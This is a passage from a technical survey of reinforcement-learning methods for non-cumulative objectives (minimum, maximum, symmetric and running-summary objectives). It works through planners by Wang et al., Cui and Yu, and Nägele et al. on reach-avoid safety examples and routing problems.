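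Here h is the step, s′ is the state that action a leads to, and the square bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For each threshold, this is an ordinary undiscounted sum of zeros and ones. The planner rounds the rewards to multiples of ε, solves the problem for every threshold, and keeps the policy for the highest threshold that at least k rewards can meet. The running time is proportional to |S||A|H/ε, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

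The method also works for rewards outside the range 0 to 1, so we can apply it to the safety margins of the four routes. The table shows the number of steps on which each route's margin q meets each threshold.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

With k = 4, the k-th largest margin is the minimum. The highest threshold that all four of a route's margins can meet is 3, and only D meets it, so the planner picks D, which never reaches the target. If the planner maximises the largest target margin instead, it picks A, which goes through the hazard.

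Wang and colleagues describe maximising the lowest reward as safe control. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Planning with General Objective Functions* (2020), one of the four reviewers suggested another term, because "safety" in the verification of computer systems already means that bad events never happen. The example of the four routes supports the reviewer's point, since C and D are equally safe in that sense, but maximising the lowest reward favours D over C because D has a wider margin. The two meanings coincide in the crash example, where the reward is only ever −1 or 0.

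A cruder method works for symmetric norms. It rounds each reward down to a power of one half, finds the policy that collects each level of reward most often, and returns the best of these policies. If a list of rewards is split by level, the triangle inequality guarantees that its score is at most the sum of the scores of the parts. If the lowest level is 1/16, there are five levels, so at least one part has at least a fifth of the full list's score. Rounding loses at most another factor of two, so the policy achieves at least about a tenth of the best score, less a small amount for the rewards below 1/16. Wang and colleagues present this algorithm, which one reviewer called very naive, only to motivate the general method.

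### Storing every achievable collection of rewards

The general method works with multisets, which are collections in which repeats count but order doesn't. It has five steps.

1. Replace every reward below c with 0, and round every other reward down to the nearest value in the list c, c(1 + δ), c(1 + δ)², and so on.
2. For each state at the last step, record the rounded reward of each action as a multiset with one member.
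3. Work backwards. For each state and action, take every multiset recorded for the next state, add the action's own reward, and record the result. Store duplicates only once.
4. At the starting state, query f on every recorded multiset and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Walk forwards. At each state, take an action that can still lead to the chosen multiset, remove its reward, and continue with what remains.

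Suppose an agent acts for two steps. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state X, where the agent can get 0 or ½. Action b gives 0 and leads to state Y, where the agent can get ½ or 1. The four possible action sequences produce only three multisets of rewards, {0, 1}, {½, 1} and {0, ½}, because a followed by a reward of 0 and b followed by a reward of 1 both give {0, 1}. If f is the minimum, the best multiset is {½, 1}, so the agent takes a and then the action that gives ½.

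A Bellman update keeps only the best value at each state. This method keeps every combination of rewards the agent could still collect from that state, and chooses among them only once the set is complete. It does this even when f is a plain sum, for which keeping the largest total would be enough. One reviewer would have preferred a method that reduces to value iteration in that case.

If c and δ are small enough, rounding to zero and rounding to the grid each change a policy's score by at most ε/4. The score the planner computes for each policy is therefore off by at most ε/2, so the policy it picks scores within ε of the best.

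### What polynomial time costs

Once rewards are rounded to n levels, a multiset of H rewards depends only on how often each level occurs. Each count is between 0 and H, so there are at most (H + 1)ⁿ multisets. The number of ordered sequences is nᴴ, which grows exponentially with H. With three levels and 100 steps, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences but only 5,151 multisets. One reviewer initially thought the bound should be nᴴ, which would have invalidated the main result, but according to the NeurIPS meta-review, the author response resolved this.

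The total running time is

(|S||A| + T) · H^Θ(log(1/c)/δ)

where T is the time for one query of f and Θ means "proportional to". For a fixed ε, this is a polynomial in H, but the number of levels is in the exponent.

For example, if a symmetric function has a Lipschitz constant of 4 and the allowed error is 0.1, each kind of rounding may change the score by up to 0.025, so c and δ are both 0.025/4 = 0.00625. The number of levels is ln 160 / ln 1.00625, or about 815, and the running time grows roughly as H to the power of 815. Halving the allowed error raises the exponent to about 1,850.

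For short horizons this bound is very loose, since there can't be more achievable multisets than action sequences. With four actions and ten steps, there are about a million sequences, and the planner could try them all. But with 815 levels, there are fewer possible multisets than action sequences only after about 800 steps, when both numbers have nearly 500 digits.

A reviewer made the same complaint, estimating that a horizon of 20 with c and δ both set to 0.02 could require up to 20⁸⁵ queries of f. That estimate relies on base-10 logarithms. Natural logarithms give about 198 levels, which raises the bound to 20¹⁹⁸. Counting the multisets exactly lowers it to at most about 10²⁸, which is still impractical.

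Wang and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how many multisets arise in realistic problems. The method looks much better if the rewards take only a few distinct values, because then no rounding is needed and n is the number of values.

### In what sense the conditions are necessary

Wang and colleagues also prove that if any one of the conditions is dropped, there are functions on which every planner fails. All three proofs use the same system, which has one state per step and two actions, both leading to the next state. The planner only chooses between two rewards at each step, so all the difficulty comes from f.

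In the example without symmetry, the reward at each step can be ½ or 1, and f contains a hidden sequence of H such rewards. The score is 1 if the agent's rewards match the hidden sequence exactly and ½ otherwise. As with a combination lock, the agent learns nothing from a wrong attempt about how close it was. There are about a million possible sequences for 20 steps and about 10³⁰ for 100 steps. Guessing at random also takes exponentially many attempts.

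A symmetric function's value doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, but their sizes can reveal that order. In the two-step case of the proof for approximate homogeneity, the reward is ⅝ or ¾ at the first step and ⅞ or 1 at the second. Sorting the rewards by size therefore recovers their order, so the function can still be defined by comparing them with a hidden sequence, as before. As H grows, the two options at each step get closer together, and with 100 steps they differ by less than 0.5%. Approximate homogeneity rules out functions whose values change so much when the rewards change so little.

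The proof for small entries again gives each step its own range of sizes, but the rewards are tiny and far apart in relative terms. With two steps, the options are ¼ or 1/16, then 1/64 or 1/256. Approximate homogeneity doesn't help here because the two options at each step differ by a factor of 2ᴴ. (The paper gives the score for a wrong sequence as ½, but its formula gives 2⁻ᴴ. The argument works either way.)

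Wang and colleagues call their three conditions "necessary and sufficient". The conditions are necessary in the sense that no planner restricted to queries can efficiently handle every function that meets only two of them. Individual functions outside the class can still be easy to maximise. For example, the discounted sum isn't symmetric, but the Bellman update maximises it easily. The pass mark at 0.5 violates approximate homogeneity, but a planner given the formula can just count the rewards of at least 0.5.

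The lower bounds are not much of an obstacle for safe control, because the designer normally writes the objective and knows its formula. An objective that depends on order may still have an efficient algorithm of its own.

### Coding the target and the hazard

Wang et al. don't discuss tasks with both a target and a hazard, so this analysis is not theirs. The single-margin objectives above led to A or D, but a different reward lets Wang et al.'s method find C. Let the reward be 0 for a step into the hazard, 1 for a step into the target and ½ for any other step, and treat a state in both regions as hazard. Reach-always-avoid then requires that no reward is 0 and at least one is 1. This condition doesn't depend on the order of the rewards, so the objective is symmetric.

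| Route | Coded rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| B | ½, 1, ½, 0 | 0 |
| C | ½, ½, 1, 1 | 1 |
| D | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 |

A score that jumps from 0 to 1 might seem to violate the conditions on small changes. But only the values at 0, ½ and 1 matter, and the designer can fill in the rest smoothly, for example with

f = max{0, min(2 × lowest reward, 2 × highest reward − 1)}

This function is symmetric, has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and gives the scores in the table. With only three levels, the planner doesn't need to round, and 100 steps produce at most 5,151 multisets. The score also shows whether the task was accomplished. If C were unavailable, the best score would be 0, which would mean that no route succeeds.

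Reach-reach works the same way, with one code for each target and one for everything else. Reaching two targets and avoiding a hazard takes four codes, which gives at most 176,851 multisets for 100 steps.

The three codes distinguish situations that the merged reward r + q does not, but they discard the sizes of the margins, so the planner can't favor a wide margin over a narrow one. If the designer instead keeps ten levels of each margin, there are 100 combinations, and the number of possible multisets for 100 steps rises to about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸. Most of these distinctions are unnecessary, because the designer probably only cares about the highest target margin and the lowest safety margin, and there are at most 100 such pairs. Nägele and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, and Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive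 Reward Aggregation*, store only a summary of this sort.

Even with three codes, the method does more computation than reach-always-avoid requires. In a known deterministic system, a planner can delete the hazard states and search the remaining states for an H-step path that visits the target. One reviewer made the broader point that existing planners for temporal logic can already express the minimum, the maximum and the k-th largest reward.

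Reach-avoid falls outside the class because it depends on the order of rewards. Route B succeeds with the rewards ½, 1, ½, 0. A route with the same rewards in reverse starts in the hazard and fails, but a symmetric function must give both routes the same score. The designer can get around this by adding a flag to the state that is set on arrival, and giving every later step a reward of ½ regardless of what happens. This makes the objective symmetric, but only because the state now records the part of the order that matters.

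The fixed horizon also means that a plan can avoid the hazard for all 100 steps and end one step before an unavoidable collision. To rule this out, the designer would have to include in the hazard every state from which a collision is inevitable, and finding those states is a main purpose of reachability analysis.

### Disturbances and random transitions

The general method chooses actions only for the states along its planned path. If a gust of wind pushes an aircraft off that path, the policy's next action is arbitrary. The planner could use its stored multisets to choose a new plan from the new state, but it doesn't allow for gusts when it chooses the original path, for example by keeping the aircraft further from the ground.

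The reviewers mainly criticized the restriction to deterministic systems, and one of them asked what makes random systems different. The difference arises in step 3 of the method, because if an action can lead to either of two states, a policy needs a plan for each. With 1,000 achievable multisets at each state, there are a million pairs to consider, and one step earlier there may be a trillion combinations.

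The planner can avoid this by tracking past rewards instead of future ones. The state includes the multiset of rewards collected so far, and the agent receives a single reward at the end, equal to f of the final multiset. This is an ordinary MDP, so the standard Bellman update maximises the expected score. The number of states is multiplied by the number of multisets, but the method works whether or not transitions are random.

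In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) prove a result of this type. Their agent receives d rewards at each step and maximises the expected value of a nonlinear function W of the d totals. W can be the product of the totals, for example, which can select the balanced compromises that weighted sums miss. Their algorithm includes the totals so far in the state, rounds them down to multiples of α, and takes time proportional to |S|²|A|(T/α)ᵈ, where T is now the number of steps. It handles random transitions, and its guarantee holds if W is smooth.

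The symmetric functions of Wang and colleagues fit into this framework. With n reward levels, each step can add 1 to the count for its level, so d = n and the number of levels is again in the exponent. For reach-always-avoid, two counts are enough, one for steps in the hazard and one for steps in the target. W is 1 if the hazard count is 0 and the target count is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. This W isn't smooth, but without discounting the counts are whole numbers, so α = 1 introduces no error. The expected value of W is the probability of success.

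Peng and colleagues tested their method only in deterministic environments. In one, an agent had 20 steps to collect resources on a 15 × 15 grid where a third of the cells held enemies, with a steep penalty once damage exceeded 2. Their method scored 3.4 on average, and the best of four other methods scored 1.4. It also did best in most versions of a taxi task, but not all. In one version, the score was the smaller of the totals for two groups of passengers. Their method got 3.0, while a method that alternates between the best policies for each group got 4.1.

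McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, covers constraints that must hold with certainty or with a given probability, including when transitions are random. The planner adds a cost budget to the state and, with each action, chooses a budget for each possible next state. This makes a single Bellman update as hard as the knapsack problem (choosing which items to pack into a bag of limited capacity), so McMahan rounds the costs. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best permitted policy and exceeds the cost limit by at most ε. If each step in the hazard costs 1 and the limit is 0 with certainty, any violation is at least 1, so a policy computed with ε < 1 never enters the hazard. A zero budget is therefore not a problem here, as it is for Lagrangian training.

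Adding memory doesn't always make exact planning feasible. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that makes several attempts and counts only the best one. The agent needs to remember only its best total so far and its current attempt's total, but finding the exact optimum is still computationally hard, and the paper provides an approximation scheme.

All these guarantees require a finite table of states. Wang and colleagues leave very large state spaces to future work. Their method is hard to combine with a neural network because it stores a set of multisets for each state, whereas Q-learning stores one number per action. Adding counts or totals to the state seems more promising, since a network can take them as extra inputs. Peng and colleagues consider this the most exciting next step.

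### Rewarding the set of places visited

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Submodular Objective Functions*, study another objective that ignores order, and allow random transitions from the start. The score depends on the set of state-action pairs the agent has visited, and it is submodular, meaning each visit adds less the more the agent has already covered. This suits exploration, where seeing a room a second time adds little. Their algorithm repeatedly solves ordinary planning problems in which the reward for each visit is its estimated extra contribution, then picks at random among the resulting policies. For H steps, it guarantees only about 0.4/H of the best score in general, or 2% for 20 steps. In deterministic grid worlds, choosing the best of these policies instead of a random one beat every baseline on average. A follow-up for several agents, *Cooperative Multi-Agent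 Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (2026), keeps only a short window of past steps in the state, with an error that depends on how much visits before that window still affect the score. Neither objective helps much with avoiding a hazard if an extra visit can never lower the score, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues assume, because an agent that has reached the target would lose nothing by then entering the hazard. Reach-reach fits better, since the number of different targets visited is submodular and equals 2 exactly when the agent has reached both.

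## Cui and Yu (2023): replacing addition in the Bellman update

Wang and colleagues' general method stores every collection of rewards that the agent could still obtain. Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, instead keep a single number for each state and action, as Q-learning does, and change only the operation that combines a reward with the value of what follows. Their main application is communication networks, where many important quantities aren't sums. For example, data can't flow through a chain of links faster than the slowest link allows, so a route's quality depends on its smallest link rate.

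### The generalised update

In Q-learning, the agent moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Cui and Yu replace the plus sign with a function g of two numbers:

Q(s, a) ← g( r, γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

If outcomes are random, the update averages the right-hand side over rewards and next states. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so the method also works with neural networks. The table gives g for the ordinary sum and for Cui and Yu's three examples, where v is the discounted value of the next state. The last step has no next state, so its value is r.

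| Objective | g(r, v) |
|---|---|
| Sum | r + v |
| Minimum, or bottleneck | min(r, v) |
| Maximum | max(r, v) |
| Harmonic mean | 1 / (1/r + 1/v) |

Applying the minimum update repeatedly gives min(r₁, γr₂, γ²r₃, …), which is the minimum reward only when γ = 1. With a smaller γ, a late negative reward counts for less than an early one, so the agent has a reason to postpone failures. But discounting also shrinks late positive rewards, and this can change which route looks best.

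The harmonic mean requires positive rewards and a fixed number of steps. If a car drives two stretches of equal length at 30 and 60 km/h, its average speed is 40 km/h, rather than the arithmetic mean of 45. The update gives 1/(1/30 + 1/60) = 20, and multiplying by 2, the number of stretches, gives 40. Cui and Yu acknowledge that this objective reduces to a sum, since maximising it is the same as minimising the sum of 1/r.

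Not every objective has a suitable g. Cui and Yu require optimal substructure, meaning that the best plan from the start must contain the best plan for the remaining steps. Maximizing the second-largest reward lacks this property. A future with rewards 4 and 4 beats one with rewards 5 and 1, because their second-largest rewards are 4 and 1. After a first reward of 5, the order reverses, because the second-largest rewards become 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues' thresholds can handle this objective, but no update can do so if it keeps only the best value at each state.

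Cui and Yu also want an objective that the agent can compute by updating a fixed number of statistics. The minimum needs only one, while the median needs more and more as the sequence grows.

### Earlier work

The maximum was the first operation to replace addition. According to *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), Quah and Quek made the first attempt in 2006, but they swapped the order of the average and the maximum in their derivation, which is a mistake when outcomes are random. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) gave an update that uses the maximum and proved that it converges. They were interested in drug design, where a chemist needs one very good molecule and the quality of the intermediate ones doesn't matter.

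Gottipati and colleagues first tested the maximum update on a small grid of gold mines, where the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has 11 steps. The route along the bottom row earns a total of 27.5, with a largest reward of 6. The route up the left edge and along the top row earns 26.8, with a largest reward of 9. In ten runs of each method, Q-learning always learned the bottom route and the maximum update always learned the top one. Almost every cell between the two rows carries a penalty of 8. They attribute the maximum agent's poor totals early in training to its attempts to cross these cells, since a penalty can't lower the maximum. Ignoring penalties in this way would be a serious problem if they stood for hazards.

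In the drug-design experiments, the best predicted activity against three HIV-related targets rose slightly, from 7.89 to 7.97, from 7.55 to 7.67 and from 9.05 to 9.20. On drug-likeness, another of the five reward functions, both methods reached the same maximum of 0.948, although Gottipati and colleagues claim an improvement on all five.

The general form is also older than Cui and Yu's paper. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) study v(s) = E[f(R, v(s′))] for a broad class of functions f, partly to model how people and animals discount the future. For example, someone may prefer $1 now to $2 in a week, but $2 in 20 weeks to $1 in 19. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal. Cui and Yu's contribution is to start from an objective and ask when the corresponding update finds the policy that maximises it.

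### Two theorems

The first theorem is about convergence. It requires that g never widen the gap between two possible values of the future:

|g(a, b) − g(a, c)| ≤ |b − c| for all a, b and c

The proof adds one step to the proof for the ordinary Bellman update. After the discount has reduced the gap between two sets of estimates, the condition ensures that g doesn't widen it again. If γ is below 1, repeated updates therefore converge to the same values from any initial estimates, whether or not outcomes are random.

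The minimum meets this condition. If two estimates of the future are 2 and 5, a reward of 6 leaves them unchanged, so the gap stays at 3. A reward of 3 turns them into 2 and 3, which shrinks the gap to 1, and a reward of 1 turns both into 1, which removes it. The maximum also meets the condition, as does the harmonic form if all the numbers are positive. Multiplication doesn't, because a reward of 10 turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 10.

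This shrinking can make learning faster. With a maximum, the target for a state stays fixed while the immediate reward is larger than the estimate for the next state, whereas a sum changes whenever that estimate does. Veviurko and colleagues compared the two updates on a chain of five states with a goal at the end, randomly skipping up to 90% of the updates for steps into the goal. When they skipped many of these updates, learning with the maximum reached the best policy significantly sooner.

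Convergence doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is any good. The second theorem adds two requirements. Rewards and transitions must be deterministic, and g must be monotonic, so that a better future never leads to a worse total:

b ≥ c implies g(a, b) ≥ g(a, c)

Subtraction, g(a, b) = a − b, meets the first condition but not this one. Suppose the first reward is 0 and the agent can then choose a second reward of 1 or 5. The best possible score is 0 − 1 = −1, but the update uses the higher value at the second step, which gives 0 − 5 = −5.

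To prove the theorem, Cui and Yu take the value function of an arbitrary policy and apply the update to it. Letting the agent pick the best next action can't lower any values. Because g is monotonic, further updates can't lower them either, so the limit is at least as high as the values of any policy. In a deterministic system, the limit is also the score the agent gets by always taking the action with the highest value.

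### Routing, discounting and loops

One of Cui and Yu's examples is a network with a source s, a destination t and four relays. The task is to find the route whose smallest link capacity is as large as possible.

| From | Links, with capacities |
|---|---|
| s | to a: 4; to b: 6 |
| b | to a: 7; to c: 9; to d: 3 |
| a | to c: 8; to d: 5 |
| c | to d: 4; to t: 3 |
| d | to t: 5 |

The minimum update with γ = 1 solves this backwards. The flow from d is 5. The flow from c is 4 through d and 3 directly, so c's value is 4. The flow from a is 4 through c and 5 through d. The flow from b is 5 through a, 4 through c and 3 through d. The flow from s is 4 through a and 5 through b. The best route is therefore s, b, a, d, t, with a flow of 5.

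The ordinary update adds up the capacities and selects the path s, b, a, c, d, t, which has a total of 30 instead of 23 but a flow of only 4. It detours through c because every extra link adds to the sum.

The choice of γ = 1 matters here because the agent finds the best route on this network only if γ is above about 0.93. With γ = 0.9, the best route would score min(6, 6.3, 4.05, 3.645) = 3.645, and the shorter route s, a, d, t would score min(4, 4.5, 4.05) = 4. The agent would choose the shorter route, although its flow is only 4.

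Without discounting, however, the convergence proof fails, as it does for the ordinary update. Cui and Yu justify γ = 1 by noting that the MDP is finite, but that isn't enough if the agent can return to a state it has already visited. Suppose relays x and y have a link of capacity 9 in each direction, and each has a link of capacity 5 to the destination. If the first guess is 9 for both links between x and y, the update returns min(9, 9) = 9 for both every time, so the data bounces between the relays and never arrives. A first guess of 0 leads to the correct value of 5. The network above has no loops, so every route ends after a few links and the first guess doesn't affect the result.

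Discounting causes another problem for safety in processes that never end. If the safety margin is 3 at every step, the discounted margins 3, 3γ, 3γ², … approach 0, and so does their minimum. Every policy that stays safe forever therefore has a value of exactly 0, however wide its margins. A policy that enters the hazard has a negative value, but discounting brings that value close to 0 if the policy enters late, and a neural network could easily fail to distinguish it from a safe policy. Reachability analysis avoids this by discounting differently, as a later section explains.

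### Why random outcomes break it

Suppose the objective is the expected minimum of the rewards, without discounting. The first reward is 1, and the agent then chooses between a sure reward of 0.8 and a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

The update starts with the second step, where the gamble is worth 1 on average and the sure reward 0.8. It picks the gamble and gives the whole sequence a value of min(1, 1) = 1. But the smallest reward with the gamble is either 0 or 1, so the expected minimum is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the sure reward. The update overvalues the gamble because it counts the reward of 2 in full when averaging, even though that reward can't raise the minimum above the first reward of 1.

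The update handles some random outcomes correctly. If the first action leads by a coin toss to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, the update averages min(1, 0) and min(1, 2), which gives the correct 0.5. The error arises when the update combines the average over a random outcome with an earlier reward. Gottipati and colleagues' convergence proof takes the average before the maximum at every step, so the values it describes can be wrong even for an immediate coin toss.

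This error can only make the value too high for the minimum and too low for the maximum. Veviurko and colleagues give an example in which the first reward is 6 and the agent then chooses between a risky option, which gives 12 or 0, and a safer one, which gives 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The update values these options at 6 and 8, but their true expected maxima are 9 and 8, so the agent wrongly picks the safer one.

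In safe control, overestimating the minimum is the more dangerous error. If we subtract 0.5 from every reward in the first example and treat the results as safety margins, the gamble has a value of 0.5, which looks safe even though the gamble leads into the hazard half of the time.

A possible defence is that the update correctly optimises a different objective. Van Hasselt and colleagues take this view of their own equations, where the choice of f defines what the value means. In one example, they replace the discounted value γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1 for positive v. Suppose action a leads to a state worth 1, and action b leads with probability 0.1 to a state worth 20 and otherwise ends the process. With γ = 0.5, a is worth √2 − 1 = 0.41 and b is worth 0.1 × (√21 − 1) = 0.36. The agent prefers a, although b leads to twice as much value on average, which they describe as risk aversion. The defence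 is reasonable if the aim is to model behaviour or speed up learning. But a designer who wants to keep an aircraft off the ground cares about what happens on actual flights, and the minimum update can rate a flight as safe when it has an even chance of crashing.

Even with random outcomes, the minimum update computes the exact probability of staying out of the hazard if the reward is 1 outside the hazard and 0 inside it, the number of steps is fixed, and there is no discounting. All values then lie between 0 and 1, so min(r, v) equals r × v, and multiplying by a known reward gives the same result before or after averaging. The error with random outcomes therefore comes from using margins of different sizes instead of only recording whether the agent is in the hazard.

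For other rewards, the usual fix is to add a record of past rewards to the state, as Nägele and colleagues do in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*. Veviurko and colleagues tested a version of this for maximizing the largest reward, in a maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. Their algorithm solved the maze when the state included the largest reward so far, but was highly inconsistent without it.

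### What the experiments test

Cui and Yu tested the minimum update on two standard problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the usual reward is 1 for each step the pole stays up. Cui and Yu instead gave a reward of −1 when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.95. Over six training runs, the agent learned about as fast as one trained on the usual sum, even though the comparison used the usual score.

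This experiment is only weak evidence for using the minimum. Each run ends when the pole falls, so it has at most one nonzero reward. If the pole falls after T steps, the discounted minimum and the discounted sum are both −γᵀ. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty for failure can replace a reward for survival, which would also be true with the ordinary update.

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and break bricks. The minimum agent received −1 for each missed ball and nothing for breaking bricks. It learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary agent and reached a somewhat lower score over three training runs. Cui and Yu suggest that it learned to keep the ball in play but not to aim at the most bricks. They present both problems as evidence that the minimum is a workable alternative, not that it is better.

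The wireless experiment is a much stronger test. Three data flows must cross a 1,000-by-1,000-metre square containing 65 nodes, using eight frequency bands. One agent builds each route link by link, choosing at each step among the ten nearest nodes and the available bands. Links on the same band interfere with each other. The objective is each flow's smallest link rate, averaged over the three flows. Cui and Yu trained three methods on 380,000 random layouts and tested them on 1,000 new ones.

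| Method | Links per flow | Average bottleneck rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum update | 13.0 | 1.76 Mbps |
| Monte Carlo | 13.8 | 1.42 Mbps |
| Sum | 31.2 | 0.21 Mbps |

As on the small network, the sum agents did badly because each extra link earned them more reward. They built long chains of short links, which also caused more interference. This shows that the sum of link rates is a poor objective for routing, but few engineers would have chosen it.

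The comparison with Monte Carlo is more informative because both methods optimize the same objective. The Monte Carlo method, from Cui and Yu's earlier work, uses the actual bottleneck of each completed route as the training target. Early in training, one bad exploratory link can therefore spoil the targets for all the links before it. The minimum update instead uses the estimated value of the best continuation. It learned noticeably faster, and its final rate was 24% higher.

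Neither theorem covers this experiment, because each agent sees only part of the network and its results depend on what the other agents do. Cui and Yu acknowledge that the values may not be optimal with such a partial view. The good results therefore suggest that the update is useful outside the conditions of the theorems, at least for routing.

Experiments also support the maximum. Veviurko and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push or slide a puck to a goal, with a reward based on the puck's distance from it. The standard algorithm failed to learn either task but learned both when used with their maximum objective. None of these experiments combines a target with a hazard.

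### The four routes

The test problem from the first section is deterministic and has a fixed number of steps, so both of Cui and Yu's theorems apply, and γ = 1 causes no difficulty. The designer still has to combine the target margin r and the safety margin q into one reward and choose an operation.

| Route | Minimum of q | Maximum of r | Minimum of min(r, q) | Maximum of min(r, q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
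| A | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

None of the four objectives selects C. The minimum of q selects D and the maximum of r selects A, as they did with Wang and colleagues' method. The other two objectives use the smaller of the two margins at each step. The minimum of this value over time is positive only if the agent is in the target at every step, so all four routes fail equally. Its maximum is positive if the agent is ever in the target while outside the hazard, whatever happens before or after, so A and B tie for first. With γ = 0.9, the same routes come first in every column.

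The reach-always-avoid score is the smaller of a route's best target margin and its worst safety margin. Route C scores 1 and the other three score −1. But no choice of g can maximise this score in general, even if g receives both current margins instead of one reward.

Suppose the agent can choose between two futures. Future X has a best target margin of 1 and a worst safety margin of 3, and future Y has a best target margin of 3 and a worst safety margin of 2. Ignoring the agent's past, Y is better, by 2 to 1. If the agent has already passed through a state where both margins are 3, X is better, by 3 to 2, because the agent no longer needs Y's larger target margin. The update stores one number for each future and always takes the higher one, so it makes the same choice in both cases. To choose correctly, the agent needs to know its best target margin and worst safety margin so far, and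 the current state contains neither.

For margins, then, the stronger of Sharpless and colleagues' two criticisms applies, and Cui and Yu's update is not able to handle the task without extra memory. It can do so if the designer gives up the sizes of the margins. Take the three codes that made the task symmetric for Wang and colleagues' method, with 0 for the hazard, 1 for the target and ½ for everything else. Let the value after the last step be ½, and let

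g(x, v) = min(1, 2xv)

where x is the code of the state the agent enters. This operation is not one of Cui and Yu's examples. The hazard turns any value into 0, the target doubles the value up to a limit of 1, and any other state leaves it unchanged. Working backwards gives 0 for A and B, 1 for C and ½ for D. The agent chooses C, falls back on D if C is unavailable, and can tell from the value whether the task is possible.

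This g is monotonic, which is enough for a deterministic system with a fixed number of steps. But it violates the first theorem's condition, because a visit to the target doubles the gap between 0 and ½. Choosing other numbers for the three outcomes wouldn't help, because a visit to the target has to turn a safe future into a success and leave a crash as a crash, which always widens the gap between them. In a system with loops, the update may therefore have several solutions. For example, an agent that circles safely outside the target keeps its value from the initial guess. Random outcomes also cause errors, since a value of ½ can mean either a safe future without the target or an even chance of success and a crash. If the agent visits the target first, the update turns both into 1.

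Of the other two tasks, reach-avoid is better suited to a single number. Nothing after arrival matters, and reachability analysis has an update for it that meets both of Cui and Yu's conditions if g may receive both margins. Reach-reach is harder than reach-always-avoid because even simple codes don't work for it. As with the agent between two targets, the better future depends on which target it has already visited, so no fixed ranking of futures is always right.

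## Carrying a running summary of the rewards: Nägele et al. (2024) and Tang et al. (2025)

Cui and Yu's update overrates the gamble in the previous section because it compares the two options without accounting for the first reward. An agent that stored a list of all its past rewards could choose correctly, but the list would grow at every step. For many objectives, a few numbers are enough. For the minimum, the agent needs only the smallest reward so far. For the mean, it needs the number of rewards and their sum. For the standard deviation, it also needs the sum of the squared rewards. The agent updates these numbers after each reward and doesn't need to store the reward itself.

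### Paying the agent for changes in the objective

In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele and colleagues add such a summary to the state and also change the reward. Let f be the objective, which assigns a score to any list of rewards. At each step, the agent receives

new reward = f(rewards including this one) − f(rewards before this one)

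where f is 0 before the first reward. If the original rewards are 3, 5 and 1 and f is the minimum, the successive values of f are 3, 3 and 1, so the agent receives 3, 0 and −2. These add up to 1, which is the minimum. The same happens for any f, because every intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the last value remains.

The table gives some examples, where x is the latest original reward.

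| Objective f | Summary | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Minimum so far, m | min(0, x − m) |
| Maximum | Maximum so far, m | max(0, x − m) |
| Mean | Number of rewards n, total S | (S + x)/(n + 1) − S/n |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | Number of rewards, mean, mean of squares | New ratio − old ratio |
| Highest running total | Distance d below the highest total so far | max(0, x − d) |

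For the minimum, maximum and mean, the first step simply pays the first reward. (The paper's own formula for the mean divides by one step too many.)

The result is an ordinary MDP, since the new reward and the next summary depend only on the current state, the current summary and what happens at this step. Nägele and colleagues prove that every policy has the same expected total in the new problem as its expected f in the original one, whether or not outcomes are random. Ordinary algorithms therefore apply, along with their convergence guarantees. A programmer can implement the conversion as a layer of code between an existing environment and an existing algorithm, without altering either. Because the equality holds for every policy, not just the best one, training that stops early has still been improving the expected f.

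In the example from the previous section, the running minimum is 1 when the agent has to choose. The gamble changes the minimum by −1 or 0, which is −0.5 on average. The sure reward of 0.8 changes it by −0.2. The agent therefore takes the sure reward, and its expected total is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is the correct expected minimum.

Nägele and colleagues use a similar example in which the best choice depends on the past. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a first reward of 1, the gamble lowers the minimum by 0.3 on average, and the sure 0 lowers it by 1. After a first reward of −1, the gamble lowers it by 0.1 on average, and the sure 0 doesn't lower it. The best policy is to gamble only after a 1, which gives an expected minimum of −0.15.

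Without memory, the agent has to make the same choice in both cases. Nägele and colleagues calculate that an agent using Cui and Yu's update always takes the sure 0 and gets −0.5. But their calculation gives the end of the process a value of 0, which caps every minimum at 0, so the gamble's good outcome doesn't count. If the value of the last step is its own reward, as in Cui and Yu's method, the agent always gambles and gets −0.2. It still does worse than the agent with memory, but by much less.

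### Which objectives have a short summary

The agent can always summarize the rewards by storing the whole list of rewards. Nägele and colleagues show that k + 1 numbers are enough if f depends only on the number of steps and on k running quantities, each updated by a single operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. This condition covers every objective in the table, as well as the product and the harmonic mean.

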